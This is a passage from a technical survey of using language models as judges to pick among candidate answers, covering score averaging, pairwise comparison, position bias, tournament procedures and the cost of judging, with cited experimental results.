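*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this kind of averaging on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2. The judge wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each of four answers, and it had to give the one good answer the highest score. In some runs, the judge rated every answer eight times and the researchers averaged the scores.

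They also tested adding one sentence to the standard prompt, which lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. For tasks with precise instructions, they asked it whether the answer met every explicit constraint.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, with cost as a multiple of the first row.

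| Method | Accuracy | Tie rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| One rating, added criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight ratings | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight, added criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once. About 70% of the gain came with the first three ratings. With eight ratings and the added criterion, the smaller models GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81.5% and 85.8%, at only 1.2 and 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating.

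Lail and Markham counted every tie as a failure, so averaging would help less in a system that breaks ties at random. If every tie were between two answers, one of them the good one, a coin toss would raise accuracy to about 82% with one rating and 84% with eight, a difference of 2 points instead of 10. The real difference is probably somewhere in between. In a pilot on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per candidate cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

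Averaging works best when the judge gives graded scores. Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from asking a small judge the same question five times, but they took a majority vote over its verdicts. A vote keeps only the winning verdict, whereas an average of several scores can fall between points on the scale. Averaging still helps at temperature zero because the judge's output varied between runs even then, and averaging eight ratings at that setting raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

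Adding the criterion costs little, but its effect depends on the judge. With a single rating, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% and made no clear difference to its accuracy on precise instructions. With eight ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%. Lail and Markham wrote one set of criteria and didn't test other wordings, so a developer should test any criterion before relying on it. The benchmark also supplied each prompt's category, which a deployed system would have to work out itself unless it used a criterion that suited all its prompts.

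Showing the judge an example answer with its score helped less. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by one or two points with a single rating and had no clear effect with eight ratings.

All of these runs had the models' built-in reasoning switched off. Reasoning might make the ratings steadier and leave less for averaging to improve.

### Scoring separately or comparing directly

Asking which of two candidates is better forces the judge to look for a difference. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers that the judge had already scored separately. Under the new prompt, the judge could choose A, B or a tie, but could call a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable.

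| Method | Tie rate | Agreement with labels when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison gave a verdict on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

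The improvement may be overstated. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made the choice easy. As with Landesberg's main results, the separate scores may actually have come from the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. If so, part of the gain came from using a stronger judge rather than from changing the question. In two smaller tests with four candidates per prompt, separate scores recovered more than comparing every pair, a method the next section covers.

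Comparison also has a weakness. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both methods on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and on 319 misleading pairs from LLMBar. In each misleading pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
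|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Comparison was better than separate scoring on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. Ties probably explain part of its lead on ordinary pairs, since the separate scores there were single ratings rather than means. But comparison also did better on a set of ordinary chat answers where the separate scores were means, by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o.

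In one misleading pair, both answers responded to a request for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first listed many applications, and the second described a single robot vacuum cleaner, as the request required. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two directly, it chose the list because the list covered more. When it assessed the list alone, it detected that the request was for one example.

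Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge then chose. To address this, they had the judge assess each answer in a separate call, then gave it both assessments when it compared the answers. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%. Accuracy was only 68.7% when the judge wrote the two assessments with both answers in view, so most of the gain came from assessing the answers separately. On ordinary pairs, the method lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%.

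The bias was much smaller in stronger judges. Comparison lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on misleading pairs by 16 points but GPT-4o's by 2, and current models may lose less. Wang and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% by comparing and 88.0% by scoring separately, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.2% by comparing but 79.3% by scoring separately. Comparison is therefore a reasonable first choice for a strong judge, and separate scoring with the mean is a reasonable first choice for a small one.

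### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers may show *position bias*, which means favouring the first or the second answer regardless of content. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough, as the bias remained when Wang and colleagues included such an instruction in their prompts. By their measure, the bias on RewardBench was about four times as large for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-4o.

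A developer can measure position bias by running every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs this way and picks the same answer both times in 70, whichever answer is shown first in 24, and whichever is shown second in 6. Its verdict changes with the order in 30% of pairs, mostly in favour of the answer shown first. Some verdicts would change even without a swap, so running the same order twice gives a baseline.

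When the two orders disagree, the simplest response is to call a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. But this discards information, because the judge may assign a much higher probability to its choice in one order than in the other. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.40 when B comes first. The verdicts disagree, but A's average probability is 0.675, so A should win.

Averaging probabilities before choosing a verdict made a large difference for a judge with strong position bias. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined its two verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. On MT-Bench, averaging first raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. GPT-4o, which rarely contradicted itself, improved only from 88.1% to 88.4% on RewardBench.

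If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the developer can ask the judge to state the probability that A is better, and average its replies over the two orders. Stated probabilities may also be more realistic. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, they differed from the actual results by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability for A was around 0.98, A was the better answer only 61% of the time.

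Landesberg does not describe swapping the order of the outputs in the matched-pair test, so position bias may have affected the verdicts. A budget for direct comparison should allow two calls per pair, one for each order.

The order of the candidates also matters when the judge ranks them all in one call. GPT-4o was more accurate on MT-Bench when it ranked six answers at once (86.8%) than when it scored them separately (83.2%), but Wang and colleagues found more position bias in this kind of ranking than in lists built from written pairwise preferences. Six answers have 720 possible orders, compared with two for a pair, so a developer can average over only a sample of them.

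### Prompts with a pseudo-reference

MBR selection with a judge needs a prompt with room for a second answer. A specialised grader such as Prometheus already expects one, but for a general-purpose judge, the developer has to explain what the second answer is. These invented instructions show three options:

- **No reference:** "Rate the answer below from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness."
- **Pseudo-reference described as an expert's:** "Rate the answer below from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the expert's answer."
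- **Pseudo-reference described honestly:** "Rate the answer below from 1 to 5. Another answer is included for comparison and may contain mistakes. Don't lower the score just because the two differ."

The second wording resembles the false description that Wu and colleagues gave their Llama-3 judges, and it may lead the judge to mark down a correct answer for contradicting a wrong one.

In the earlier example about how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, imagine that six of ten candidates say three weeks and four give the correct answer, one week. A judge that fully trusts the "expert" gives 5 to any candidate that agrees with the reference and 1 to any that doesn't. If it scores each candidate against all ten, including the candidate itself, the wrong candidates average (6 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 3.4 and the correct ones (4 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 2.6. The wrong answer wins, exactly as in a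 majority vote, because the judge's own knowledge about eggs doesn't affect the scores.

Now suppose the judge treats the reference as a second opinion that may be wrong. It gives a correct candidate 5 when the reference agrees with it and 4 when it doesn't, and gives a wrong candidate 2 when the reference agrees with it and 1 when it doesn't. The correct candidates then average (4 × 5 + 6 × 4) / 10 = 4.4, and the wrong ones average (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 1.6.

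The honest wording seems safer, but apparently no one has tested how it affects selection. It might also lead a judge to ignore a helpful reference. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when Zheng and colleagues gave it its own separately written solution as a reference, so a model-written reference can be worth trusting when it is usually right. Honest wording may also have little effect on a specialised grader trained to treat every reference as correct.

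A developer can check this by taking questions with known answers, giving the judge a correct candidate with a wrong reference, and measuring how far the score falls under each wording.

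## Combining judgements into one choice

Once a judge has scored or compared the candidates, the system needs a rule for using those judgements to choose one. Five rules are common, and they differ in how many judgements they need and how much one wrong judgement can affect the choice.

### Five procedures

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest pointwise score, and MBR selection returns the one with the highest average score against the pseudo-references. In a *round robin*, the judge compares every pair, and the method returns the candidate with the most wins. A *knockout* pairs the candidates at random, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one remains. In *single-call selection*, the judge reads all the candidates in one prompt and names the best.

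The table counts one verdict per pair. Judging each pair in both orders, to offset position bias, doubles the figures for the round robin and the knockout.

| Procedure | Judgements for eight candidates | What it assumes about the judge | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pointwise score | 8 | It uses the scale the same way in every call | Common; random pick or a second round of scoring |
| MBR average | 56 (each candidate against the other seven) | It can make use of imperfect references | Rare |
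| Round robin | 28 | It favours good candidates on average over all opponents | Possible; random pick or average probabilities |
| Knockout | 7 | It is right in every match the best candidate plays | Random pick within the match |
| Single call | 1 | It can weigh all the answers at once, whatever their order | None, because it names one answer |

When candidates tie on pointwise scores, picking one at random ignores differences that further scoring could reveal. Landesberg simulated an alternative on 500 prompts, rescoring only the top two candidates when their scores were close. This achieved 87% of the accuracy gain from scoring every candidate five times, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

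In a round robin, the verdicts can form a cycle. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each candidate has one win and none comes first. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes *maximin*, a rule from voting theory that picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad. Another option is to use the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (2026) takes the average of each candidate's probability of beating each opponent.

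Counting wins and averaging probabilities can pick different candidates even when the judge's preferences form no cycle. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.55 chance of being better than B and the same chance of being better than C, and gives B a 0.95 chance of being better than C. A has two wins and B has one, but B's average probability is (0.45 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.70 and A's is 0.55. The average is the better guide only if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, and token probabilities are often badly overconfident.

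*Who can we trust?* also fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength and predicts each verdict from the difference between the two candidates' strengths. With one judge and a complete round robin, the model always gives the same ranking as adding up wins or probabilities. It is more useful when some pairs are missing or when judges differ in reliability.

### The arithmetic of a knockout

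A knockout tournament among eight candidates has three rounds. Suppose one candidate is better than the other seven, and the judge picks it in 80% of its comparisons, with independent errors. The tournament then selects the best candidate with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, because that candidate must win all three of its matches.

Asking for five verdicts per match and taking the majority helps a great deal if the verdicts are independent. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right:

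0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The chance of winning three rounds rises to 0.942³ = 0.84. The knockout now takes 35 verdicts instead of seven.

A round robin among eight candidates takes 28 comparisons. If the other seven candidates are equally good, so that comparisons between them are coin tosses, the best candidate comes first about two-thirds of the time, which is more often than in a knockout with single verdicts but less often than in one with five verdicts per match. With four candidates and the same assumptions, both formats return the best candidate with probability 0.64, but the round robin takes six comparisons and the knockout three.

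### What the guarantee for knockouts requires

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can become almost perfectly reliable. They consider problems where each answer is simply right or wrong. The generator writes N candidates, and the judge compares each pair K times. The proof makes two assumptions about the problem at hand:

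- Each candidate is correct with probability at least p_gen, which is above zero.
- For every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, each verdict is right with probability at least p_comp, which is above 0.5.

The probability of returning a wrong answer then has an upper bound:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of the log₂ N rounds. Both shrink exponentially, the first as N grows and the second as K grows.

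The bound is loose when each match has few verdicts. With eight candidates, p_gen = 0.3 and p_comp = 0.8, five verdicts per match give a bound above 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Twenty verdicts per match give 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14.

A second theorem covers the case where K stays fixed and only N grows. If a share p of the candidates in one round are correct, the share among the winners is at least

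p + (2p_comp − 1) · p(1 − p)

because a match ends with a correct winner if both candidates are correct, or if one is and the judge picks it. Starting from 30% correct and with one verdict per match at 80% accuracy, the share rises to 43%, 57% and then 72% after three rounds. This is higher than the 51% above because several candidates may be correct and any of them will do.

The hardest assumption to meet is that p_comp exceeds 0.5 for *every* pair. An average of 80% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the judge is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, perhaps because some wrong answers contain an error it can't detect. Asking five times then gives the same verdict each time, so the majority is still right on 80% of pairs and the best candidate's chance stays at 0.51. Repetition can even lower accuracy. If each verdict on a pair is right 40% of the time, a majority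 of five is right only 32% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested a knockout with four verdicts per match, using a mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to generate and judge the candidates. On the GPQA science questions, the knockout's accuracy rose from 45% to 55% as the number of candidates grew to 64. With eight candidates and 36 model calls, it was more accurate than majority voting over 64 candidates, which took 64 calls. When Llama-3.1-70B was the only model used, the knockout did not consistently beat voting.

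Chen and colleagues then looked only at questions where some but not all candidates were correct and the judge seemed to be right more than half the time. On these, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. For most of the models, adding candidates helped more on engineering questions than on philosophy questions. They suggest that a judge can compare two chains of reasoning, but gains little from doing so when it lacks the knowledge to settle the question.

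They also tested a *league*, which ranks candidates by their average win rate. A correct candidate can win a league even if the judge always prefers one particular wrong answer to it, as long as it beats enough of the others. A league fails when a wrong answer is persuasive enough to beat nearly every other candidate. In practice, the two formats had similar accuracy, and with 16 candidates, comparing each one with four or five random opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

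### Asking different questions in each match

If repeating one question mostly repeats the same mistake, asking several different questions should work better. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested this with knockout tournaments among eight candidates. Five *aspect verifiers* decided each match, all using the same small model but each asking a different question. For mathematics, they compared the solutions on clarity, mistakes, handling of units, use of domain knowledge and treatment of edge cases.

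Each verifier judged the pair in both orders and could abstain. If it picked different winners in the two orders, its vote went to one of the candidates at random. The candidate with more votes advanced, and a coin toss broke ties.

The generators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The five tasks were two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks. The method did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task, compared with majority voting, a reward model and yes-or-no approval of each candidate by the same five verifiers. In the remaining combination, majority voting won by one problem out of 300.

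Guan and Du also ran knockouts with a generic question, "which solution is better?", asked once or five times per match. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.2, with GPT-5-mini as the verifier. The chess task here is to name a square that a piece can legally move to.

| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.00 | 26.88 | 12.00 | 52.67 |
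| Reward model | 68.00 | 30.11 | 11.67 | 58.33 |
| Knockout, one generic verdict | 66.67 | 27.96 | 10.33 | 59.33 |
| Knockout, five generic verdicts | 69.33 | 31.18 | 11.00 | 61.67 |
| Yes-or-no approval by aspect | 78.00 | 36.56 | 12.67 | 62.00 |
| Knockout, five aspects | **82.67** | **39.78** | **15.00** | **70.00** |

On AIME, asking the judge the same generic question five times instead of once added less than three points. Replacing the repeated question with five different ones added another 13 points. The generic verdicts probably shared most of their errors, so the calculation that assumes independent errors, in which five verdicts raise 0.51 to 0.84, is far too optimistic when the judge answers the same question each time.

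With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator, the knockout with five generic verdicts did worse than majority voting on all four of these tasks, so a knockout does not in itself improve on majority voting.

Different wording may explain part of the gap. Every aspect prompt told the verifier to write out its reasoning, and if the generic question lacked that instruction, some of the gain came from the written reasoning. Two of the five mathematics prompts also asked about general correctness, so the aspects were less specialised than their name suggests. The advantage over yes-or-no approval is less certain than the advantage over voting. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, the advantage over approval was 4.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7), and on the 93 HMMT problems the interval included zero.

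The random draw made little difference to GPT-5.2's AIME score, which ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% over five draws. In matches between a correct and an incorrect solution, the majority of verifiers chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the generator and task. Each verifier's preferences were free of cycles in 89% to 98% of triples.

Guan and Du tested a full round robin in only one setting, the legal-move task with GPT-5.2, where it scored 75.67% against the knockout's 70.00%. A knockout that eliminated candidates after two losses scored 72.33%. A single sampled answer was right 57.33% of the time, and at least one of the eight candidates was right for 80% of problems. The round robin therefore recovered about 81% of the gap between those two figures and the single-loss knockout about 56%, but the round robin took four times as many comparisons.

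Developers can also use aspects to change the selection criteria without sampling new candidates. Guan and Du added a sixth verifier that preferred concise solutions and gave it three votes. The selected AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy on the two mathematics sets fell by at most three problems.

### An audit in which comparison did worse

Landesberg found that comparing every pair of answers selected worse ones than scoring each answer separately. The audit used Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each, so separate scoring took four calls per prompt and comparing every pair took six. A third method made only four comparisons per prompt, so that it would use about as many tokens as separate scoring.

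| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise recovery | Round robin recovery | Four comparisons | Tokens, round robin against pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% | 2.1 times |

The samples are small. If recovery varied between prompts as much as in the main benchmark, the margin of error would be about 13 points for 100 prompts and 21 points for 40. The differences between methods are somewhat more certain than that, because every method used the same prompts. But for both judges, using four comparisons gave better results than using all six, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

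Two features of the audit also worked against pairwise comparison. The judge made six calls for six pairs, so it saw each pair in only one order and position bias went uncorrected. The reference labels were probably scores that GPT-5 had given to single answers. If so, the pointwise judge was doing the same task that produced the labels, which would help GPT-5 most.

Landesberg also reports a much larger test with the opposite result. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the four candidates by the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. Almost none of the prompts had a complete set of comparisons. As with the matched-pair test, the pointwise scores may have come from a weaker model than the one that compared the answers. The two experiments therefore do not settle the question for chat answers.

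### One call over thirty answers

Choosing among candidates in a single call requires a judge whose context window can hold them all. *Universal self-consistency*, for example, asks the generator to choose the most consistent of its own answers. Thirty answers of up to 1,024 tokens each can fill a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096-token limit of the Llama-2 models that Wu and colleagues used in their main experiments. They therefore tested the method with two Llama-3.1 models, whose limit is 128,000 tokens.

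| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 34.2% | 42.1% | – |
| Universal self-consistency | 37.3% | 43.7% | +2.35 |
| MBR with Prometheus-2-7B | 40.2% | 45.8% | +4.85 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, one call raised the win rate by about half as much as MBR, which needs hundreds of calls. That is a respectable result for a developer who can make only one extra call.

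Universal self-consistency is closer to a majority vote on free text than to judging, because its prompt told the model to ignore quality and correctness and look only for the answer most typical of the group. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well a judge could pick the best answer in one call. The two methods also used different models to do the selecting, so the difference in gains is not due to the procedure alone.

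Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a more relevant test, in which GPT-4o ranked six answers by quality. They found position bias, so a developer should repeat the call a few times, shuffling the answers each time, and choose the answer with the best average rank. This requires a few more long prompts.

### Sampling and judging from one budget

Comparisons use tokens that could have paid for more candidates. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, gave each problem a fixed budget for everything: prompts, sampled answers and comparisons. Their method decides how to spend it while it runs:

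1. Sample an answer. If one final answer is far enough ahead of the others, return it.
2. If answers still disagree but recent samples have added few new ones, stop sampling and start comparing. Otherwise, sample again.
3. Pick one short solution to represent each of the most common final answers, and have the judge compare them in random order, up to three times per pair.
4. When the budget runs out, return the answer with the best win rate. Ties go to the answer that appeared more often, then to the one with the shorter solution.

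The generator was also the judge. The table averages accuracy over four sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | 2k tokens | 4k tokens | 8k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 55.9% | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Knockout | 54.0% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| League | 54.6% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| BOSS | 57.1% | 60.5% | 62.5% |

The knockout and the league did worse than majority voting with the smallest budget, because comparisons left too few tokens for sampling, but clearly better with the largest. BOSS adapted to the budget, starting comparisons on only 32% of problems at 2k tokens and on 94% at 8k. Across two generators, four benchmarks and three budgets, BOSS had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 cases.

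Part of this lead came from using more of the token limit. When Chang and colleagues compared the methods at equal actual token use, a method that stops sampling once the answers agree was slightly ahead at about 2,500 tokens, with 58.6% against 58.4%. At about 3,850 tokens, BOSS beat the league by 60.3% to 58.9%.

Applying different selectors to the same candidates isolated the value of judging. Majority voting scored 58.4%, repeated comparisons decided by majority vote scored 60.3%, and the full BOSS selector scored 60.5%. When majority voting was wrong but a correct answer was available, the repeated comparisons corrected 22.8% of the errors. They chose a wrong answer in 2.0% of the cases that majority voting had got right.

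The repeats were hardly independent, because the judge wrote a single letter at temperature zero and only the order of the two solutions could change its verdict. If the verdict depended on the order, the order that came up more often decided the majority of three. Both generators also date from 2024, and the method only works with answers that a program can extract and count.

### Choosing a procedure

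The studies disagree partly because they compare the procedures with different alternatives and under different limits. Guan and Du compared pairwise comparison with counts of yes-or-no approvals. With five verifiers, a count can take only six values, so candidates often tie. Landesberg compared it with scores from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues gave each method the same number of candidates in their main comparison, which favours methods that make extra calls for judging, while Chang and colleagues gave each method the same token limit.

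The task also matters. A mathematical solution often contains a specific error that becomes visible next to a correct solution, and finding it helps the judge choose the answer that matches the key. Two good chat answers may differ only in emphasis, so a forced verdict between them is often noise, and a round robin produces many such verdicts.

For problems with extractable answers and a tight budget, majority voting is the best starting point, with comparisons used only when the vote is split. With a larger budget and a capable judge, a knockout tournament that asks several different questions per match has produced the best results so far. It is better to use extra calls for new questions or for swapping the order of the candidates before repeating the same question. If there are few candidates and accuracy matters more than cost, a round robin keeps a single bad verdict from eliminating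 a good candidate.

For open-ended answers, separate scores are the safer default, preferably averaged over several calls or over the judge's score distribution. The judge can then compare only the candidates tied for first place, seeing each pair in both orders. Landesberg found comparison most useful on pairs that separate scores couldn't distinguish, but this combination still needs testing on sets of four or more candidates. If most candidates are sound, MBR suits small specialised graders such as Prometheus, which did better with a pseudo-reference than without one. A single call over all the candidates makes sense when the answers are short and the judge is strong enough to rank them consistently when their order is shuffled.

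## What selection by a judge costs

Choosing among 30 candidates can cost less than generating them or 27 times as much, depending on the procedure. The cost varies mainly because some procedures make the judge read the same answers repeatedly.

### Why a judge costs more than word overlap or embeddings

MBR selection needs a score for every pair of candidates, whichever utility function supplies it. The cost of one score varies enormously.

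ROUGE needs no model, so an ordinary processor can calculate it almost instantly. An embedder runs once per candidate and stores one vector, so comparing two candidates means comparing two lists of numbers. BERTScore also runs once per candidate, but it stores a vector for every token. Comparing two 400-token answers then takes 160,000 token comparisons, which is still a small job for a graphics processor (GPU).

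A judge can't reuse stored results in this way because it reads both answers together. A language model's representation of each token depends on all the tokens before it. A candidate's representation therefore changes with the reference before it, and the judge has to process the candidate again for each reference. It usually also writes an explanation each time.

*Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for trained translation metrics such as MetricX, which run a large network on every pair. It treats the computation needed for word overlap as negligible. It reports a time of 3.4 seconds for MetricX on a TPUv4, one of Google's AI chips, but it is unclear how many pairs that covers.

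There appears to be no published comparison of how long ROUGE, BERTScore, embeddings and a judge take on the same hardware. For models of equal size, token counts give a rough comparison. A model processes 12,000 tokens to embed 30 answers of 400 tokens each, while a judge processes about 1.26 million, or 105 times as many, to score the same answers by MBR with short explanations.

### Model calls

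The table shows how many times the judge must run for N candidates. The MBR count excludes comparisons of a candidate with itself.

| Procedure | Calls | N = 4 | N = 12 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knockout, one order | N − 1 | 3 | 11 | 29 |
| Pointwise scores | N | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 22 | 58 |
| Round robin, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 66 | 435 |
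| Round robin, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 132 | 870 |
| MBR | N(N − 1) | 12 | 132 | 870 |

With four candidates, even MBR takes only 12 calls. Going from 12 candidates to 30 multiplies the pointwise calls by 2.5 and the MBR calls by 6.6.

### Tokens and dollars

Suppose the user's prompt has 200 tokens, each answer 400, the judge's instructions 300, and each verdict, including a short explanation, 150. A pointwise call then has 200 + 400 + 300 = 900 input tokens, and a call with two answers has 1,300.

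In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page listed the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The table uses that model as both generator and judge. The costs would be the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed at the same prices in early October.

| Step, for 30 candidates | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
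|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the candidates | 6,000 | 12,000 | $0.13 |
| Single call | 12,500 | 150 | $0.03 |
| Pointwise scores | 27,000 | 4,500 | $0.10 |
| Knockout, both orders | 75,400 | 8,700 | $0.24 |
| Round robin, one order | 565,500 | 65,250 | $1.78 |
| MBR | 1,131,000 | 130,500 | $3.57 |

These costs are for one question. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would pay about $44 a day for single answers, $2,300 for 30 candidates with pointwise scores, and $37,000 for 30 candidates with MBR.

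Much of the input in MBR is repeated across calls. If each call starts with the instructions, the prompt and the reference, the first 900 tokens are identical in all 29 calls that share a reference. The model's internal results for those tokens don't depend on the text that follows, so the system can compute them once per reference and store them. It then processes 30 × 900 = 27,000 tokens for the prefixes and 870 × 400 = 348,000 for the candidates, a total of 375,000 instead of 1,131,000. Any instructions placed after the answers would fall outside the shared prefix.

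OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a prefix for Sol and $0.10 per million to reuse one. At these prices, prefix reuse lowers the cost of MBR from $3.57 to $2.14. The verdicts still cost $1.31 to write, so the saving is smaller than the drop in reading suggests. Providers have usually cached only prefixes above a minimum length, often about 1,000 tokens, so a developer might need to lengthen the instructions slightly to qualify.

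The price of the judge model matters as much as the procedure. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's stronger model, costs four times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so MBR without prefix reuse would cost $14.27 with Astra. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol on Flex, a half-price service that OpenAI is winding down. At that ratio, MBR would cost about 18 cents.

### Hidden reasoning

These figures are for a judge that writes only its 150-token verdict. Many current models first write reasoning that the user doesn't see, and providers generally charge for it at the output rate. Developers have some control over how much reasoning a model writes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort settings from "low" to "max".

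In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of about 2,900 tokens per judgement on research-level mathematics, and Qwen3-235B wrote about 12,150. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote 5,600, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, so a model with a low price per token isn't necessarily cheap to use as a judge.

At Sol's prices, verdicts of 2,900 tokens would raise the cost of pointwise scoring from $0.10 to $0.92 and the cost of MBR from $3.57 to $27.49. With verdicts of 12,150 tokens, pointwise scoring would cost $3.70 and MBR would cost $108. Prefix reuse would save little, because nearly all the money would be spent on generating the verdicts.

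Ordinary chat answers should need much less reasoning than research mathematics. Candidates also cost more when the generator reasons at length, so judging is then a smaller share of the total cost than in these figures.

### Work and waiting time

Calls that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. All 30 pointwise calls can run together, as can all 870 MBR calls, but each round of a knockout needs the winners of the previous round. With 30 candidates, a knockout has five rounds. If a verdict takes three seconds and the provider accepts any number of simultaneous calls, pointwise scoring and MBR both finish in three seconds and a knockout takes 15 seconds, even though MBR has 15 times as many input tokens as the knockout.

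Hardware limits how many pairs a judge can score at once. Wu and colleagues timed MBR with 12 candidates and 7-billion-parameter models on two A100 GPUs, with the judge scoring 32 pairs at a time. Scoring took far longer than generating the answers. Twelve candidates require 132 scores, so the judge had to run at least five batches in sequence, writing explanations in each.

In a separate test with Llama-3-70B as both generator and judge, MBR took 59.3 seconds per answer. *Speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, reduced this to 52.9 seconds with no loss of quality. Either way, the user sees nothing until the selection is finished, whereas a single answer can appear word by word as the model writes it.

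*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how waiting time grows on a single H100 GPU. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved competition mathematics problems, and two other models then checked the solutions. One was a small model that returns only a number. The other was Heimdall, a reasoning judge the same size as the generator, which assessed each solution twice.

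| Solutions | Generation | Small scoring model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.21 s | 657 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 6.65 s | 13,161 s |

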